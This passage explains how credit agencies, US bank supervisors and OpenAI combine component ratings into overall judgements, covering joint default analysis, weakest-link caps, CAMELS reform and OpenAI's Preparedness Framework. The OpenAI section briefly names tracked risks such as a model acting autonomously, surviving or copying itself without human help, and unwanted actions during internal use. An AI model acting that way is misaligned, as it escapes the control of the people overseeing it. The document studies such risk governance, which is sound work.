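If a debt has a reliable guarantee, the lender loses money only when both the borrower and the guarantor fail, so the stronger party's credit quality is at least the starting point for the rating. When a financial guarantor backs a security, Moody's generally uses the higher of the security's own rating and the guarantor's, provided the guarantor is investment grade.

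Moody's also has a method called joint default analysis, which estimates the chance that both parties fail. Moody's *Government-Related Issuers Methodology* (2020) applies it to organisations that governments own or control. If L is the lower-rated party and H the higher-rated one, then

P(L and H) = P(L | H) × P(H)

where P(L | H) is the chance that L defaults given that H does. Moody's illustrates the two extremes. A distributor may depend so heavily on one dominant supplier that it is certain to default if the supplier does. The chance that both default is then P(H), so debt that both support gets the supplier's rating and no more. A European bank and an American agribusiness usually get into trouble for unrelated reasons. The chance that both default is then P(L) × P(H), and debt that both support can earn a higher rating than the bank itself.

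For cases in between, Moody's uses a weight W that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (as dependent as possible):

P(L and H) = W × P(H) + (1 − W) × P(L) × P(H)

The next table assumes a default probability of 5% for L and 1% for H. It compares a guaranteed debt, where the lender loses only if both default, with a two-party basket, where the investor loses if either defaults.

| W | Basket: loss if either defaults | Guarantee: loss only if both default |
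|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.95% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 5.475% | 0.525% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Depending on the contract, a debt that relies on two parties can be riskier than either of them, as with the basket, or safer than both, as with the guaranteed debt. Greater dependence between the parties makes the basket safer and the guaranteed debt riskier. At W = 1, the weaker party's rating is exactly right for the basket, and the stronger party's is exactly right for the guaranteed debt. At any lower W, these ratings overstate the safety of the basket and understate that of the guaranteed debt. The right rule therefore depends on both the contract and how far the parties' failures coincide.

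Governments often rescue companies they own without having promised to, so Moody's adds a probability of support, S:

chance of loss = (1 − S) × P(L) + S × P(L and H)

With the same default probabilities, a W of 0.9 and a 95% chance of support, the result is 1.1%, slightly worse than the government's 1%. The weaker the company is without support, the more a small doubt about support matters. On Moody's scale, A1, A2, A3 and Baa1 are consecutive ratings in descending order, and Caa1 is far below them. If a company would be rated Caa1 without support and its government is rated A1, the company needs a 100% chance of support to be rated A1. With a 99.5% chance it is rated A2, with 99% A3 and with 98% Baa1.

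Nobody can estimate the chance of support precisely, so Moody's sorts it into broad ranges and uses only four levels of dependence (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%). In one example, a state-owned water company would be rated Ba1 by itself, and the government is rated Baa1. With 90% dependence and at least a 91% chance of support, the company is rated Baa2 or Baa1.

Joint default analysis has a troubled history with banks. *Moody's methodology change sparks controversy* reports that the Icelandic bank Kaupthing was among the first to receive the top rating, Aaa, when Moody's revised its approach in 2007. One analyst expected more than 200 banks to follow. Moody's then decided to revise the "controversial" method, and Wood wrote in *Broken joints* that the episode left the agency's reputation "in tatters". Kaupthing collapsed in October 2008, along with Iceland's other two large banks.

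A change in the rating method can also lower ratings when neither party's finances have changed. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) reported that Moody's cut the ratings of 221 municipal bond issues with bank letters of credit after revising how it rates jointly supported debt.

### How liability determines the rule

When several parties share an obligation, S&P Global Ratings' project finance criteria use their highest, lowest or average rating, depending on who must pay if one fails. The last column of the table gives an example in which one party is rated A and the other BB.

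| Liability | Rule | Result for A and BB |
|---|---|---|
| Each party is liable for the whole obligation | Highest rating | A |
| Each party is liable only for its own share | Lowest rating | BB |
| The project can replace any of the parties | Average, weighted by share of the obligation | Between A and BB |

If some parties are replaceable and others are not, S&P takes the lower of the weakest irreplaceable party's rating and the average for the replaceable ones.

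Two builders who are each liable for the whole job are much like a borrower and a guarantor, because the stronger must finish the work if the weaker fails. But builders on the same site also rely on each other, so when S&P compares the funds available with the cost of replacing the stronger builder, it adds the cost of replacing the weaker one.

Averaging suits a group of replaceable buyers because losing one costs the project only part of its income. S&P may ignore weak buyers who account for up to 15% of the obligation, but then gives the project no credit for their contracted payments.

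When each party is liable only for its own share, the lowest rating among them sets a ceiling on the project's assessment. This weakest-link rule can understate the combined risk, as it does for baskets of debt. If five partners each have a 1% chance of failing to pay, and the project needs all five payments, the ceiling corresponds to a 1% risk, although the real risk may be close to 5%. The flaw matters less here than for baskets because the project's assessment can be lower than the ceiling for other reasons.

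Like the Risk Priority Number, S&P's average has the problem of treating ranks as quantities. For a company that operates in several countries, Moody's *Impact of Sovereign Credit Quality on Issuer Ratings* (2026) avoids this by converting each government's rating to an expected loss rate before averaging. If half the business is in a country with an expected loss of 0.1% and half in one with 5%, the average is 2.55%, about 25 times the safer country's rate and half the riskier one's.

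### Criticism of rating caps

A cap can discard a lot of information about a project's strengths. S&P Global Ratings has a separate cap for buyers who habitually pay late, set at one full grade below the buyer's own rating or at bb+, whichever is lower. A project that sells to an A-rated government therefore stays below investment grade if the government habitually pays late, even if it always pays in the end. S&P may already have accounted for payment delays in its cash forecasts, so the cap could penalise the project twice.

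One respondent to the draft criteria thought the ceiling for contractors took too little account of a project's protections, and wanted it to include those not readily available as cash. S&P Global Ratings refused because a project needs ready money to keep building while it replaces a contractor. This is a good reason if the project might otherwise run out of cash within months, but it does not explain why slower protections should count for nothing when the project also has enough cash to wait for them.

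S&P's analysts can move an assessment up or down by one notch if they think the formula has missed something, but under the final criteria this adjustment can't override a cap. An analyst who thinks a cap is wrong must depart from the criteria. S&P did so less than seven weeks after publishing them. S&P Global Ratings' *High Speed Rail Finance (1) 'BBB+' Rating Affirmed* (2023) states that the agency made the exception to reflect the project's dependence on its two main sources of revenue, and kept the rating at BBB+. Such exceptions let analysts use their judgement to override a cap, but they make ratings harder to predict from the published rules.

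A government's credit rating can also limit the ratings of companies in its country. Moody's rates most companies at or below their government because a government can tax the whole economy and because a national crisis usually hurts both. These reasons are weaker for an exporter that earns most of its money abroad. Moody's describes its approach as "principles-based and not formulaic", and may rate a company above its government if it expects the company's lenders to lose less than the government's. For a company that operates in several countries, Moody's may also check whether it could still pay its debts without its earnings from high-risk countries. A separate country ceiling still limits how far above the government's rating most companies' ratings can be, and Moody's considers it highly unlikely that it would rate a government-owned company more than two notches above the government.

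## Supervisory ratings of US banks

A weak supervisory rating can limit a banking group's ability to expand, because US law reserves certain activities for groups that count as "well managed".

Supervisors rate a large banking group at two levels. The Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, rates the holding company that owns the group's banks, and each bank gets its own rating under a system called CAMELS. The Board applied a weakest-link rule to large holding companies until it relaxed the rule in November 2025. Under CAMELS, examiners choose the composite rating by judgement. Regulators revised CAMELS in 2026 after complaints that one component, management, counted for too much.

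### What "well managed" status permits

The Board explains in the Federal Register (2025) that a group meeting the conditions of the Bank Holding Company Act can elect to become a financial holding company. Such a company may go beyond banking into activities such as underwriting and dealing in securities. It can also buy or invest in certain financial companies without asking the Board first, and it qualifies for faster handling of some applications. A group that loses the status may need approval for deals it could previously make freely.

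To qualify, the holding company and every bank it owns must be well capitalised and well managed. One badly managed bank therefore disqualifies the whole group, however good the others are.

To be "well managed" under the Act, a company or bank needs a composite rating of 1 or 2 on the five-point CAMELS scale, or the equivalent under another system. It also needs at least a satisfactory rating for management, "if such a rating is given". A less than satisfactory rating on this one component is therefore disqualifying even when the composite is 1 or 2.

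### The rating system for large institutions

The Board adopted a separate rating system in 2018 for bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets and for the US holding companies of foreign banks with at least $50 billion. It has three components:

- capital planning and positions: whether the firm has enough of its owners' money to absorb losses, and plans well for keeping it
- liquidity risk management and positions: whether the firm can find the cash to meet its obligations when they fall due
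- governance and controls: how well the firm's directors and managers run it, including risk management, internal audit and compliance with the law

Supervisors give each component one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Broadly Meets Expectations | The firm is strong enough to operate safely in a range of conditions |
| Conditionally Meets Expectations | Material weaknesses may put its future safety at risk if it does not fix them in time |
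| Deficient-1 | Deficiencies put its future safety at significant risk |
| Deficient-2 | Deficiencies threaten its safety now, or have already made it unsafe |

Under the original rule, an organisation lost "well managed" status if it received a single Deficient-1 or Deficient-2 rating. The Board reasoned in 2018 that an organisation was not in satisfactory condition overall unless it was sound in capital, liquidity and governance. Plentiful capital, for example, doesn't help a bank that can't pay its depositors on time. Smith made the same argument about river water.

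Under the rule, a single deficient grade was enough to fail a firm, but lesser weaknesses were not. A firm with three grades of Conditionally Meets passed, although each indicates a material weakness, while a firm with two grades of Broadly Meets and one Deficient-1 failed. The Board would also presumptively take formal or informal enforcement action against any firm with a deficient grade.

### The change of November 2025

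On 5 November 2025 the Board relaxed the rule, effective January 2026. A firm with one Deficient-1 grade can now still count as well managed if its other two grades are Conditionally Meets or better. A firm loses that status if it has two Deficient-1 grades or one Deficient-2.

| Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Well managed | Well managed |
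| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Well managed |
| Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Deficient-1 | Not well managed | Not well managed |
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-2 | Not well managed | Not well managed |

Both rules can be written as a limit on total penalty points. A firm gets no points for either of the top two grades, one point for a Deficient-1 and two for a Deficient-2. The old rule allowed no points, and the new one allows one. Of the 64 possible sets of grades, 8 passed under the old rule and 20 pass now.

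The new rule involves very little compensation, although adding up points makes it look like an average with a cutoff. A firm with a Deficient-1 in governance needs only the capital and liquidity grades that the old rule already required. If the Board had required Broadly Meets in both other components, so that strength there offset the deficiency, 11 of the 64 sets of grades would pass, and the one in the third row of the table would fail.

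According to Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025), in *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, the system covered 36 holding companies in the third quarter of 2025, and 17 of them (47%) were not well managed. The Board's staff estimated that the change would make seven of the 17 well managed. Those seven must each have had exactly one Deficient-1 rating and no Deficient-2 ratings.

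Only three of the seven would gain the full legal status, because the Act also requires every bank in the group to be well managed, and at each of the other four at least one bank still fell short. The Board removed the weakest-link rule across a holding company's components, but the Act still applies one across the companies in a group.

The Board made the same change for holding companies that mainly sell insurance. It supervised four of these under a similar system, and the change would reclassify one of them as "well managed".

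### The staff's reasons

Chaffee and colleagues observe that the vast majority of large institutions had plenty of capital, sound liquidity and good assets, yet almost half of them were not well managed. The staff conclude that the old rule misrepresented the firms' strength.

However, if capital and liquidity were sound nearly everywhere, most of the deficient grades were probably in governance and controls. Good capital does not show that those grades were wrong, because a separate governance rating is meant to find problems that the financial figures don't yet reflect. The mismatch shows that the old rule gave governance a veto, which is a reason to change the rule only if governance should not have one.

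The Board also cites experience, saying that since 2018, firms with one Deficient-1 and two acceptable grades have generally had enough strength to operate safely, even under stress. This is plausible because a Deficient-1 describes a risk to the firm's future, and the Board doesn't consider the firm's current condition to be materially threatened when it gives one. But large banks seldom fail, so a few years of experience with 36 firms can't establish how dangerous a Deficient-1 is. Some commenters on the proposal named firms that had failed and objected that the new rule would have treated certain of them as well managed.

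The staff also want the system to match the Board's other rating systems, and point out that none of those derives a firm's composite from a single component. This is correct for composites but leaves out the separate requirement for the management rating. A bank with a CAMELS composite of 2 and a management rating of 3 does not count as well managed, whatever its other ratings, so a single component can also remove that status under CAMELS.

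The severity of the permitted weakness may also differ. Under the CAMELS definitions proposed in 2026, a bank with a composite of 2 raises no material concern about its safety and soundness. That description is hard to apply to a firm rated Deficient-1, which the Board defines as one whose prospects for remaining safe are at "significant risk".

The remaining reasons are that firms would spend less on compliance and that the newly qualified ones could invest in new businesses more easily. Chaffee and colleagues concede that firms may take more risk because they will have less incentive to fix a single Deficient-1, but they expect continued supervision to limit this. The Board also dropped its presumption of enforcement action for Deficient-1 grades and now decides case by case, so a firm with one such grade faces less pressure from both the rating and the threat of enforcement.

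For some firms, the incentive becomes stronger. Suppose a firm is rated Deficient-1 in both liquidity and governance. Repairing just one of them would not have changed its status under the old rule, but it restores that status under the new rule, and repairing the other then has no further effect on it. The new rule therefore encourages a firm with two deficiencies to fix the easier one, which may not be the more dangerous.

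### Barr's dissent

Michael Barr, one of the Board's governors, opposed the change. *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2025) gives the example of a firm rated Conditionally Meets for capital and Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Such a firm could have significant weaknesses in its capital and serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit, anti-money-laundering controls and consumer compliance, yet it would now count as well managed and could buy other companies.

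Barr's example shows the new rule at its weakest, because nothing in the firm offsets the deficiency. The staff's description of firms with ample capital and good liquidity fits a firm with two grades of Broadly Meets much better than it fits this one. The published totals don't show how many of the seven newly qualified firms resemble Barr's example.

Barr argues that it is unlawful to treat a firm as well managed when its governance and controls grade is deficient. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 and later reforms require a satisfactory management rating, if supervisors give one, before a group may use the powers of a financial holding company, and he considers the governance and controls grade to be a management rating.

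The Board answers in a Federal Register footnote that it treats the three grades together as equivalent to a composite. It does not designate any of them as the management rating, because each evaluates a different aspect of management. On this view, supervisors don't give a management rating, so the gate never applies.

Under the old rule, a firm with a deficient grade for governance lost the status whether or not that grade was a management rating. Now the tolerance for one Deficient-1 can extend to governance only if the grade is not a management rating. The component names give some support to the Board's reading, since two of them cover planning or risk management as well as the amount of capital or cash. But governance and controls is the only component devoted entirely to how the firm is run, which makes it the closest thing in the system to the management rating that the Act describes.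 If Barr is right, the Board could still tolerate a single Deficient-1 in capital or liquidity.

Barr also objects that the Board passed over a more moderate option discussed in its own proposal, under which supervisors would give each firm a composite rating based on a view of the whole firm, including its management. He describes the Board as now requiring two deficient categories, rather than one, before a firm loses its status, although a single Deficient-2 rating is still enough.

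An examiner who chose the composite by judgement could distinguish between firms that the new rule treats alike, accepting a Deficient-1 in a firm with excellent capital but not in the firm from Barr's example. But the examiner would not have to make that distinction, and a lenient one could pass both. Firms would also find the result harder to predict than under a rule that counts deficient grades.

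Barr quotes the Independent Community Bankers of America, the trade association for small banks, which shared some of his concerns. It warned that the change would speed up mergers and worsen the problem of banks that are too big to fail. The association had a commercial interest in the outcome because its members compete with the large groups, but Barr gave the same warning about large firms that want to grow despite weak governance.

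### CAMELS and its composite

The composite approach that Barr prefers already exists for individual banks. CAMELS, officially the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System, dates from 1979. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the number of institutions under the agencies' supervision at more than 8,500, from the smallest credit unions to the largest banks. The initials stand for six components:

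- capital adequacy
- asset quality, which mainly concerns the risk that borrowers won't repay
- management
- earnings
- liquidity
- sensitivity to market risk, such as losses from a change in interest rates

Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then use their judgment rather than a formula to give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. The composite is generally closely related to the component ratings, but examiners may give some components more weight than others, depending on the bank.

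The definitions set loose limits on the composite. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, the agencies' coordinating body, proposed text in the Federal Register in May 2026 under which a bank with a composite of 1 generally has only component ratings of 1 or 2. A bank with a composite of 2 generally has no component worse than 3, and a bank with a 3 generally has none worse than 4. The composite can therefore usually be at most one grade better than the worst component, which is a softened weakest-link rule. Within that limit, the composite depends on judgement.

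The next table applies these limits to four invented banks. The last column combines them with the legal requirement that the composite and management ratings both be 1 or 2.

| Bank | C | A | M | E | L | S | Mean | Best composite generally allowed | Can it be well managed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.17 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 | 2 | No |
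| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 2 | Only if the examiner overlooks weak finances |

Banks 1 and 2 have the same mean and the same worst rating, but Bank 2 fails because its weakness is in management. Bank 3 has the best mean of the four but fails because of its liquidity. Bank 4 stays within the limits for a composite of 2, but a bank with that composite should also have satisfactory financial performance, and five ratings of 3 are little evidence of that. An examiner would probably give it a composite of 3.

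Supervisors keep the ratings confidential, so depositors and investors don't see them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS reform arrives federal regulators propose sweeping supervisory changes* (2026) notes that banks generally can't challenge them in public. The wording of the rating definitions matters more because outsiders can't check how examiners apply it.

### The influence of management

The existing text tells examiners to give management "special consideration" when they assign the composite. Banks complained that management carried too much weight. The agencies then analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that components and composites generally moved together, although how closely varied a good deal over time. Management seemed to be the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The Federal Register notice gives no figures for this, so it is unclear how much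 more influential management was than the other components.

The instruction to give management special consideration should have made it influential, so its influence does not prove that examiners gave it too much weight. Similar scores on the other components could also explain it. Saltelli and colleagues showed with university rankings that a component on which everyone scores alike hardly affects the order. If most banks had good capital and earnings in recent years, management would have been one of the few components that still distinguished them.

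The ratings also overlap. The existing management component includes the bank's overall performance, so poor earnings can lower the management rating, which then appears to explain a poor composite. Deleting the instruction would reduce the deliberate extra weight on management but not the overlap, which needs a different remedy.

The May proposal would delete the sentence on special consideration for the management component, which the council thought examiners could read as playing down the other five components. It would also drop the bank's overall performance from the factors that determine the management rating. Examiners could still weight components differently from bank to bank, so the composite would not become an equally weighted average.

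Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a management rating of 3 would still prevent a bank from qualifying as well managed, however little management counted towards the composite. The council can't change the Act, but the proposal would also change the criteria for a 3.

### When poor management becomes a financial risk

Under the proposal, a bank would generally get a 3 or worse for management only if poor risk management resulted in "material financial risk", though unreliable financial reports, a failure to safeguard assets and significant breaches of the law could also lead to a 3. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) describes the aim as emphasising material financial risks over policies, procedures and documentation.

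Three factors would disappear from the list used to rate management: its depth and succession plans, its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and its willingness to serve the community's banking needs. Examiners could add an unlisted factor only if it was critical to assessing the bank and exceptional circumstances or new business practices justified it. They would have to document their reasons.

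The composite would change similarly. Weak risk management alone could not justify a composite of 4 or worse unless it had visibly damaged the bank's finances or created a material financial risk. A composite of 3 would also require unsatisfactory finances, a material financial risk or significant lawbreaking.

Suppose a bank's directors fail to question a rapidly growing lending business. The loans are new, so few borrowers have missed a payment, and capital and earnings still look good. An examiner could argue that the lack of oversight already creates a material financial risk, and the bank could reply that its figures show none. The proposal does not settle who is right, because it does not define how likely and how large a loss must be for the risk to count as material.

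Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that commenters from banks, credit unions and supervisors all expected the undefined term to cause problems later. A vague threshold leaves banks unsure what could lower their ratings and examiners unsure which warnings those ratings can include.

Clifford Rossi (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, arguing that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. The lending example supports him if examiners read the threshold narrowly and wait for the figures to worsen. If they read it broadly, they could still act early, and the change would mainly stop them from lowering ratings over incomplete paperwork.

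The council acknowledges in the Federal Register that banks may neglect practices that no longer affect their ratings, and that a neglected risk could later become material and cause losses. It expects these costs to be modest.

According to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*, the banking industry asked the agencies to go further by setting sharper limits on downgrades, and suggested that they might abolish management ratings altogether. The Act requires a satisfactory management rating only if supervisors give one, so abolishing these ratings would let a bank pass the test on its composite alone.

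### Whether one component should drive the composite

Debevoise's *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes a narrower management component with less influence on the composite as central to the reform. The FFIEC also asked whether the revised text should state that no single component should drive the composite, and whether an examiner should have to give additional justification if one does.

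Such a rule would fit poorly with the definitions in the same document. Bank 3 has five perfect ratings and a 4 for liquidity, and the definitions generally rule out a composite better than 3. The liquidity rating is meant to have this effect. A liquidity rating of 5 is an even clearer case, because it means that the bank needs immediate outside help to pay what it owes, however good its other five ratings are.

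A requirement to explain would be easier to defend than a prohibition. An examiner can justify the composite for Bank 3 in a sentence, but it takes more work to explain why weak management should lower the composite of a bank with good finances. That might discourage examiners from lowering it even when they would be right to do so.

The council also asked in the Federal Register whether it should be rare for management to get a less than satisfactory rating when all the other components are satisfactory. This would limit the management rating, which matters more than its weight in the composite suggests because of the legal gate. It would also make the rating less useful. If examiners could criticise management only after capital, assets, earnings or liquidity had deteriorated, the management rating would mostly repeat what the other five already show.

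The case for such a limit is strongest where examiners count one fault more than once. They separately review areas such as consumer protection, money laundering and information systems, and often include the findings in the management rating. The descriptions of the other components also refer to management's ability to identify and control risks. A faulty plan for raising emergency cash could therefore lower both the liquidity and management ratings, and through them the composite. An average would count the fault twice, but an examiner using judgement can notice the repetition and allow for it.

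The proposal would replace much of that general language with specific practices. For liquidity, examiners would consider emergency funding plans and cash-flow forecasts instead of management's general capability. Findings from the separate reviews would count only if they affected the bank's overall financial condition, posed a material financial risk or reflected significant lawbreaking. The council still asked whether this was enough, and whether including legal compliance in the management rating would count one violation more than once.

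Deducting twice for the same fault is sometimes justified. If the plan is faulty because directors never ask to see such plans, the bank may have similar faults elsewhere, and a lower management rating adds information that the liquidity rating doesn't contain. An isolated error should lower only the liquidity rating.

### Do the ratings predict failure?

Research reviewed in the proposal gives a reason for caution. The Federal Register notice cites a 2025 study by Correia and co-authors as evidence that supervisory ratings in their current form have been more informative about bank failure than balance-sheet figures alone. Other work it reviews indicates that the ratings contain information about banks' condition that balance sheets and other public material do not readily provide.

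The study supports keeping examiners' judgement in the system. It covers ratings produced under the existing instructions, which give special consideration to management, and there is no comparable evidence yet for a revised system. Tying ratings more closely to measurable financial condition could make them more like the balance-sheet figures they outperformed.

The finding does not show which component supplies the additional information. Examiners read loan files and question managers, so some of their advantage may come from the asset quality rating. To justify giving management special weight, a researcher would have to show that a composite with that weight predicts failure better than one without it. The council did not report such a comparison, and its analysis of the 2000–2025 ratings measured what determined the composite, not whether the composite was right.

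Later bank failures are also an imperfect test of the ratings, because supervisors act on the ratings. A poor rating can bring restrictions and closer supervision, which may lead a bank to fix its problems and survive. The rating then looks like a false alarm in the data. The ratings may therefore identify dangerous banks better than a simple comparison with later failures suggests.

Downgrades may also reduce lending. The council cites a 2017 study by Kupiec and colleagues in which banks' loans grew substantially more slowly after a downgrade, and it argues that fewer downgrades over immaterial faults could increase lending. The study tried to control for other causes, but banks with problems might have lent less anyway. A weak bank may also need to slow its lending. The council's argument depends on how many downgrades were over immaterial faults, and the council gives no estimate of that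 number.

### The revision of December 2026

The council announced its final version on 4 December 2026. According to FFIEC (2026), it keeps the basic structure of six components and a composite, but focuses ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition and risk profile. The announcement does not mention whether the council deleted the sentence on special consideration, or what it decided about composites driven by one component. *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) describes the revision as one of several steps by the Trump administration to give non-financial matters less emphasis in bank supervision.

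The council can only recommend the new system, and each agency has to adopt it separately. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expected to publish its own proposal shortly. Until it adopts the changes, its examiners will keep using the old system, including the special consideration for management.

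## OpenAI's risk scorecard for releasing models

Unlike bank supervisors, who rate companies that other people run, OpenAI rates its own AI models and decides whether to release them. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a model's overall score was the worst of four ratings. Since April 2025, OpenAI has rated three areas separately and no longer combines the results. In September 2026, it released a model that had the worst possible rating in one of those areas.

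### Four categories and two limits

OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent catastrophes, by which it meant severe harm to many people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rated each model in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The levels were low, medium, high and critical. For release, the boundary that mattered was between medium and high:

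| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-protected systems without human help, or carries out a detailed attack plan by itself |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or helps an expert develop a new one |
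| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation | Is as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended AI research that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

OpenAI rated each model twice. For the first rating, it tested the model without safeguards, including versions it had trained further for a particular kind of misuse, to find the worst case it knew of. It then ran the same tests on the model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Two limits applied to this second rating:

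- OpenAI could deploy a model only if it was at medium or below.
- OpenAI could develop a model further only if it was at high or below.

If a model rated high in any category before safeguards were added, OpenAI had to strengthen the model's security against theft, because someone who stole it could get around the safeguards.

OpenAI could still release a model that it first rated high. In one of its example scenarios, a new model is rated high risk for persuasion, the company adds safeguards, further tests put the model at medium, and the company approves it. OpenAI also noted that restricting a model to trusted users could be an effective safeguard.

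A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff made recommendations, but the company's leadership made the final decision and could act without the group. The board could reverse the leadership's decision.

### Why the highest level counted

*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary of the framework, describes a model's score as its highest risk level in any category. OpenAI said that responding when any one category gets worse, instead of waiting for all of them, "ensures we err on the side of safety", because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. It also described the categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could envision.

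That is a good reason not to wait for all four categories to worsen, but many rules, such as adding up the levels, would also respond before then. OpenAI did not compare using the highest level with using a sum or an average. It could have made a stronger case with Smith's argument about river water, since a model's weakness at hacking does not make up for its ability to help a novice build a biological weapon.

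The overall score was the highest of a model's four risk levels, and a model could be deployed only if that score was medium or below. This is the same as requiring all four levels to be medium or below, so the overall score added nothing to the deployment decision. OpenAI could drop it without making models easier to release, as long as it kept the limit on each level.

Like every weakest-link rule, OpenAI's scorecard needs a given level to be about equally bad in every category. OpenAI explained each threshold in words but did not measure them all on one scale of harm, and it called its thresholds speculative. The framework does not show that a "high" rating for persuasion is as dangerous as a "high" rating for cybersecurity.

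In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the highest-level rule and the separate limits for deployment and further training. He also warned that no small team can find everything a model can do before the public tries it, so the thresholds need a safety margin. The highest-level rule doesn't provide that margin, because if testers miss a dangerous ability in every category, even their highest rating will be too low.

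### GPT-4o's scorecard

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes a published scorecard. GPT-4o was a model that could hold spoken conversations, and OpenAI concluded that its voice did not meaningfully increase the risks in the framework. The Safety Advisory Group recommended these ratings, all of them before safeguards:

| Category | Rating | What that level meant in the framework |
|---|---|---|
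| Cybersecurity | Low | Helps attackers only with tasks other than programming, such as translation |
| CBRN | Low | Is about as useful as textbooks and search engines |
| Persuasion | Borderline medium | Is about as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation |
| Model autonomy | Low | Takes single actions when told to |

The GPT-4o system card states that the category with the highest risk rating determines the overall rating, so OpenAI classified the model as medium risk. The model was within the deployment limit before OpenAI counted any safeguards.

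Averaging the ratings requires converting them to numbers. If low is 1, medium 2, high 3 and critical 4, GPT-4o's average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25, which is closer to low than to medium. Both the weakest-link rule and the averaging rule would have allowed its release. The next table compares the two rules on GPT-4o and four invented models, assuming that the levels are ratings after safeguards and that the averaging rule allows release at 2 or less.

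| Levels | Average | Highest-level rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medium, three low (GPT-4o) | 1.25 | Release | Release |
| One high, three low | 1.50 | Block | Release |
| One critical, three low | 1.75 | Block | Release |
| Four medium | 2.00 | Release | Release |
| One high, three medium | 2.25 | Block | Block |

Averaging would allow the release of a model that could attack almost any computer system, as long as it was harmless in other ways. That model would get a lower risk score than one rated medium in all four categories. Of the 256 possible combinations of risk levels, 16 pass under the highest-level rule and 66 pass under averaging.

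These results depend on spacing the four levels equally, which the definitions do not support. Suppose low is worth 0, medium 1, high 5 and critical more than 5. A model with four mediums averages 1 and passes a cutoff of 1, while a single high raises the average to at least 1.25 and the model fails. With these numbers, the average leads to exactly the same deployment decisions as the highest-level rule. An average is dangerous here when it treats the step from medium to high as no bigger than the step from low to medium.

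A critical post about the release, also titled *GPT-4o system card*, called the high thresholds "alarmingly high" and argued that the medium ones did not matter at all. For release decisions, the post was right about the medium thresholds, since OpenAI could deploy a model rated either low or medium. OpenAI later removed the low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work.

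### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a tracked category. It also kept the biological and chemical parts of the CBRN category but moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "Research Categories", where it studies risks without setting formal thresholds. It argued that researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI split model autonomy too, making AI self-improvement a tracked category. A model's ability to act alone for long periods and its ability to survive or copy itself without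 human help became research categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

Only two levels remain. High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open a new one. Each threshold has its own safeguards:

| Category | What a model at High can do | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and protection against misuse before external release |
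| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting important flaws | The same two, plus protection against the model's own unwanted actions when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research engineer | Security controls |

If a model reaches Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

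According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI has replaced the scorecard with a Capabilities Report, which records the thresholds a model has crossed. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and advises leadership on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

The new rule has no overall score, but it is as strict as the old one in that a good result in one category cannot offset a bad result in another. For example, a model rated High for both biology and cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards for both.

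The bigger change is that OpenAI no longer has to rate a model again after adding safeguards. In 2023 it had to retest the protected model and place it at medium or below. Now it rates the model's abilities without safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The four-level rating was crude, but it gave outsiders a much more specific claim to dispute than the new standard does.

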